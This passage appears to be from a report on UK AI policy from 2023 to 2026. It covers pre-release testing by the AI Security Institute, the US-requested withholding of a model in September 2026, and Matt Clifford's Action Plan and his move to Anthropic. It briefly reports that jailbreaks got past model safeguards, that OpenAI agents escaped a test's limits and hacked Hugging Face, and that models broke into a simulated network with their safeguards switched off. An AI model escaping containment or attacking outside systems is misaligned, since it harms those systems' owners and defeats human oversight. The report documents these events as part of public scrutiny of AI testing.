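Sunak had announced on 26 October that the Taskforce would become a permanent institute. Hogarth described its mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Michelle Donelan's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plans for Parliament in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), whose foreword called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Day to day, the change was smaller than this language suggests, as the chair, the board and the research team carried on.

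Companies were slow to give access. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. A month later, Hogarth gave a more positive but broadly similar account in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). He wrote of "real engagement" from the companies since Bletchley, and said that the institute had tested one frontier model, which he didn't name, before its release.

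The institute published its first results that May, from tests of models that were already public. Its researchers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on these models. By then the institute had more than 30 technical staff, with Leung as chief technology officer, and had released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It had also agreed with its new American counterpart to make their tests compatible.

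That partnership produced the first detailed public evidence that the Bletchley arrangement could work. In November 2024 the two institutes published results from their joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. Both models were already on sale when the results came out, so outsiders could read the findings but not influence the release.

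By the spring of 2026 pre-release access seemed routine, at least for Anthropic's models. In April the institute evaluated the company's Claude Mythos Preview and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

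### September 2026: a model that Britain did not see

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, which had just hired Clifford, launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners could use. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to the institute for pre-release testing, although it had given similar American organisations access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

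The news caused alarm in Britain. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some people feared Washington alone would now review frontier models. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons with Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister.

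At first this looked like the case Clifford had described to Butler, in which a company walks away. On 24 September, Politico gave a fuller explanation, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior administration official said the reason was that these were American companies and the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

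Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Its launch announcement had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of American organisations, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests that Anthropic was following Washington's wishes more than avoiding scrutiny, though the reports don't establish whether the White House made its request before the launch.

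The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, American officials must have gone first with the earlier Mythos and Fable models too, and still left the institute time to test them before release. Only the length of the wait would then have changed in September.

Within weeks, Britain had regained its access, or at least been promised it. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and that he had worked closely with the United States to arrange this. He was "very confident" about the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

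In 2023 Clifford worried that competition might tempt companies to cut testing short. He had no obvious reason to worry about the US government. He told MPs that his team had been in touch with the White House and the Commerce Department weekly and then daily before the summit, and that Gina Raimondo had given a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership at Bletchley. As he described it, the agreement had no provision for one participating government asking companies to withhold a model from another.

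Chi Onwurah, who now chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already asked about legislation for a different reason. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering legal requirements.

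A British law could require a company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, which would deal with the commercial pressure Clifford described. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. Parliament also could not easily compel an American company to hand over a model against the wishes of the American government. The stronger case for legislation is that it would keep a model off the British market until the institute had tested it.

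### December 2026: testing without safeguards

OpenAI's cooperation went further in one respect than Clifford had asked. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports the two models' results on its hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger security than the one Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, and its designers had not planted a way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

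The researchers ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and warned that the results therefore do not show what the public version, which has them on, would do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Even so, the difference between the old model and the new ones is large, and a test of the public version might have missed it if the safeguards had made the models refuse.

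Under Clifford's 2023 principle, the institute would have tested the chatbot that customers get. Switching off the safeguards closes one gap in that approach, because testers can then distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. Both models were already public when the institute published its results, so the results are better evidence of how deeply it can now test than of how early. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future, and will again need their consent.

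## Clifford's influence on UK AI policy after the summit

Clifford, who had negotiated the summit for Rishi Sunak's government, went back to Entrepreneur First in November 2023 but kept a seat on the AI Safety Institute's advisory board. His next large job in government came after Labour won the general election of July 2024. Within days Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, asked him to write a plan for using AI to raise economic growth.

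The UK government's register of Clifford's appointments lists him as the plan's lead reviewer from 22 July to 3 September 2024. Work on the plan continued after that, since its footnotes cite a web page accessed on 3 December. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, and Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser the same day. He would report to Keir Starmer and Kyle, advise on carrying out the plan and act as an ambassador to the leading AI companies, according to Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*.

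His appointment was due to last a year, but Greenberg's *PM Appoints New AI Advisor* reports that he left after about six months for personal reasons. Jade Leung succeeded him, dividing her time between Downing Street and her job as the institute's chief technology officer. Clifford was an adviser too briefly to carry out much of the plan himself, so his influence in these years rests mainly on what he wrote.

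### What the Action Plan recommended

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains 50 recommendations. Most concern the foundations of an AI industry, such as computing power, data and skills, or the use of AI in public services and business. The last is about building British companies at the frontier of AI.

Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least 20-fold by 2030. He assumed that by then each pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing, so 20 times the capacity would need only about two and a half times the spending on chips.

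The 20-fold increase in the public computing resource is also small compared with the growth in computing power used to train frontier models. According to the plan, developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and Clifford expected similar growth by 2029. The expanded public resource can support useful research, but it can't train a rival to the leading models. Clifford expected private companies to own most of the computing power in Britain, and "sovereign" computing, which the state owns or allocates, to be the smallest part.

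To attract private data centres, he proposed AI Growth Zones, where the government would speed up planning permission and the supply of clean power. He suggested putting them in former industrial towns and piloting one at Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. A new National Data Library would open at least five valuable public data sets to AI researchers and companies, and the government could offer data and computing time together to persuade them to settle in Britain.

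The plan's method for public services was "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials would track what AI could do, run quick trials, and pay to spread the successful ones across a whole service. Clifford thought that government already had good AI projects but that most were small and isolated. He wanted departments to be able to buy a small trial quickly, with paperwork increasing only as contracts grew, and to pay technical staff at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

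The final recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. It could invest in companies and offer them data, computing sites and close collaboration with the security services. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their technology. Clifford modelled the unit on Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, both of which steered private industry. It was an unusual proposal from a venture capitalist, but he reasoned that the existing companies were too far ahead for the market alone to fund a new challenger within two or three years.

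Clifford recommended that ministers keep expanding the AI Safety Institute and quickly clarify how they would regulate frontier models. He said any such rules should prioritise preserving the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built. He also wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation. If that failed, he suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could license trials of AI products that broke a sector's normal rules and accept liability for the consequences.

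### What ministers accepted and delivered

Ministers agreed to 47 of the recommendations on the day of publication, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They partly agreed to two more, a licensed data set of British media and easier immigration for graduates of leading AI universities. They responded to the remaining one, on copyright, only by saying that they had launched a consultation.

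The government sometimes promised very little when it answered "Agree" to one of Clifford's recommendations. For example, it agreed to run national tenders for AI in public services, but promised only to "scope options". *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a January progress update from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Ministers were counting the promises in their own response, some of which were much easier to fulfil than what Clifford had recommended.

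Still, the government had named five Growth Zones, which it credited with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, had opened in July 2025, and ministers had committed £2 billion to the 20-fold expansion. The National Data Library had more than £100 million. The new Sovereign AI Unit, chaired by James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, had up to £500 million, but its main investment phase was not due to start until April 2026. The update also listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do, so most of the data centres had yet to be built.

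Some of the successes were not Clifford's. Starmer noted in his foreword to the update that AI now assisted with a third of the health service's chest X-rays, through the AI Diagnostic Fund. That fund already existed when Clifford wrote the plan, and he cited it as an example to follow.

Ministers gave the institute £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. But in their response to the plan, ministers had also promised to consult on legislation for the most powerful models and said they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. The update mentions neither. This is its most important omission for pre-deployment testing, because the institute continued to rely on the companies' consent.

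### Did Clifford change his mind?

In 2023, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people would adopt only safe AI and that scrutiny should focus on the most powerful models. The plan reflects both arguments. It describes good regulation as a way to make adoption faster and wider, supports the institute's testing of frontier models, and recommends that regulators make things easier for everyone else.

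Only two of the plan's 50 recommendations, on the institute and on tools for checking AI systems, deal mainly with safety. The plan does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, which were central to the summit Clifford negotiated. Kyle had asked for a plan about opportunities, so its limited attention to safety is weak evidence that Clifford worried less about the dangers than before.

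His use of one phrase changed more clearly. In 2023 he used "AI takers and AI makers" as shorthand for an unsolved problem of fairness to poorer countries. The plan left those countries out of the argument and turned the phrase into a national ambition, that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

In 2023 Clifford wanted the government to examine AI companies' models. In his 2025 plan, he also wanted it to be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI". These roles can conflict, because a government that owns shares in an AI company, or hopes the company will build a data centre in a struggling town, has more to lose by objecting to the company's next model. Clifford argued that a stake in the industry would give the government influence over the industry's values and safety. That is plausible for a British company that needs public money, but much less so for an American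 company that doesn't.

So Clifford's view of which companies need scrutiny hardly changed, but his view of how government should relate to them changed in more than emphasis.

### Shares, copyright and American companies

Clifford was advising on policy for an industry in which he had invested widely. The register, last updated in February 2025, lists 40 companies in which he had invested directly, including Entrepreneur First, the defence AI company Helsing and the San Francisco Compute Company. A plan for government to buy from start-ups, invest in them and give them computing time could make such holdings more valuable.

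The department responded by setting conditions on the adviser post. Clifford could make no new investments in AI, computing or digital skills, and could not change the size of his existing holdings without written permission. He had to stay out of public procurement decisions, and out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left the post. He also agreed to try to sell his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed. The register records that he sold them all.

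These restrictions are serious, and they would stop him from steering a contract to a company he partly owned. They do less about policies that help the whole sector, from which he could gain without favouring any one company. Removing that conflict would have meant making him sell all his investments or choosing someone without any, who would probably have known less about start-ups. The published conditions also apply only to the adviser post. The register lists none for the six weeks in 2024 when he was lead reviewer and the recommendations were taking shape.

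The plan's clearest defeat was over copyright. Clifford recommended reforming the rules on text and data mining to make Britain "at least as competitive as the EU". Text and data mining means copying works in bulk so that a computer can analyse or learn from them. EU law lets companies do this unless the owner of the work has opted out. Clifford argued that legal uncertainty was holding back both AI and the creative industries. Artists objected that an opt-out makes them responsible for protecting work they already own, against companies whose copying they may never discover.

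Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, and the composer Ed Newton-Rex helped to stop the opt-out. By September 2026 they were warning Australia against a similar scheme, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*. Clifford's other proposal on creative work, the licensed data set, had more success, although ministers had been less enthusiastic about it. By January 2026 twelve cultural institutions were piloting a marketplace for licensing their digitised collections.

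The third objection is that "sovereign" AI left Britain dependent on the United States. The plan calls DeepMind a local success, but Google has owned it since 2014. The plan also allowed the new unit to work with companies "already at the frontier", nearly all of which were American. Clifford could reply that Britain is, in the plan's words, "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation", and that a share in someone else's success is better than none. He would have a point, since in 2023 he had expected single models to cost up to $6 billion, far more than the unit's whole budget of £500 million. But a stake of that size buys little control, so the plan could not make Britain as independent as the word "sovereign" implies.

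### The Anthropic job

By the summer of 2026 Clifford's main public post was as chair of the research funding agency ARIA, a position he had held since 2022. In a later letter to MPs, Chris McDonald, the minister responsible for ARIA, wrote that officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). They decided that he could still chair ARIA and agreed safeguards with him in August. He would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and he would not use what he learned at ARIA to Anthropic's advantage.

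Anthropic's hiring of Clifford as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. He would lead its work with governments outside North America. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously. The day before the news, the company had launched a model without giving it to the AI Security Institute for early testing, but no report connects the two events.

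Chi Onwurah objected two days later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter of 4 September, calling the post "a global lobbying role" and saying that keeping the ARIA job alongside it created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person leave the room. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said there was no conflict.

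Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day. He said he did not want his new role to become "a distraction" from the agency's work. Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked him to stay until 6 November so the government could look for a replacement, as Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but said "important questions remain".

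Accounts differ on whether Clifford left voluntarily. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford told a critic on X that nobody had asked him to resign, and McDonald's letter also describes the decision as his own. These accounts are compatible. Ministers had approved the arrangement in August and had no obvious wish to reverse it, but Clifford gave up a plan he had announced four days earlier, and the only known change in between was the public criticism.

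The critic was Tom Darling, writing in openDemocracy. His strongest point was that the chair of ARIA, which had £800 million to give to promising research, could learn what young British companies were working on and what they were worth, while Anthropic was buying start-ups, including a biotech firm for a reported $400 million. Darling also argued that British AI companies would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who had every important official's phone number, and had got them because he was supposed to be the companies' champion.

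Darling got one detail wrong. He wrote that Clifford would stay at ARIA for six months as interim chair. McDonald's letter and Clifford's announcement both give 6 November as the end date, two months after he decided to leave.

McDonald published stricter safeguards for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic. Clifford had to stay out of any decision on the wider AI sector that might benefit Anthropic disproportionately, keep sensitive government information confidential, and avoid using his position to help the company's fundraising or public profile. He also had to watch for any public positions Anthropic took that might conflict with his duties. ARIA would report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

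The ban on partnerships is easy to check, but the rules on information are much harder to enforce because nobody can see whether a chair who has read a confidential proposal is thinking of it in a meeting at his other job. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict becomes too serious to manage, though he did ask officials to look at strengthening the process. Officials had also missed a simpler option, which was to replace Clifford when his term ended. Clifford wrote that he had completed his first full term as chair in August, the month in which officials were agreeing how he could stay. The search for a successor had not begun by 18 September, when McDonald wrote.

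The rules on jobs after public office offered little help. Former ministers must seek official advice before taking such jobs, and Sunak did so before he became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had been without access to government information for 14 months, but that it was hard to show that everything he had seen was obsolete. It gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise the company on specific UK policies.

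Clifford had been out of Downing Street for about as long when he made his own move, but he still held a public post, and his new job was dealing with governments. The published terms of his adviser role restricted his investments for ten weeks after it ended and required him to discuss with the Permanent Secretary any inside information he held. They set no waiting period before he could work for an AI company.

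### Who shapes the policy now

By the time Clifford joined Anthropic, UK AI policy was already centred on a new body. Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, had set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government on 24 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, although ministers modelled both on the Vaccine Taskforce. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, a former science minister who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it politically and attends Cabinet.

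The new Taskforce directs the government's whole AI strategy. Its stated aims, growth and better public services, are much closer to those of Clifford's Action Plan than to those of the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose board he joined in 2023. Burnham also moved responsibility for the AI Security Institute into the same central office. This brings the institute nearer to the Prime Minister, but the people promoting AI and those testing it now answer to the same office.

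Several of Clifford's colleagues from 2023 still work on AI in government. Ollie Ilott, who ran the Frontier AI Taskforce day to day, is now director general of the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September and became the new Taskforce's security adviser and vice-chair of the AI Security Institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

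Clifford had been vice-chair before her. The announcement does not mention him, and McDonald's letter covers only ARIA, so neither document gives the date he left the board of the institute, which tests his new employer's models.
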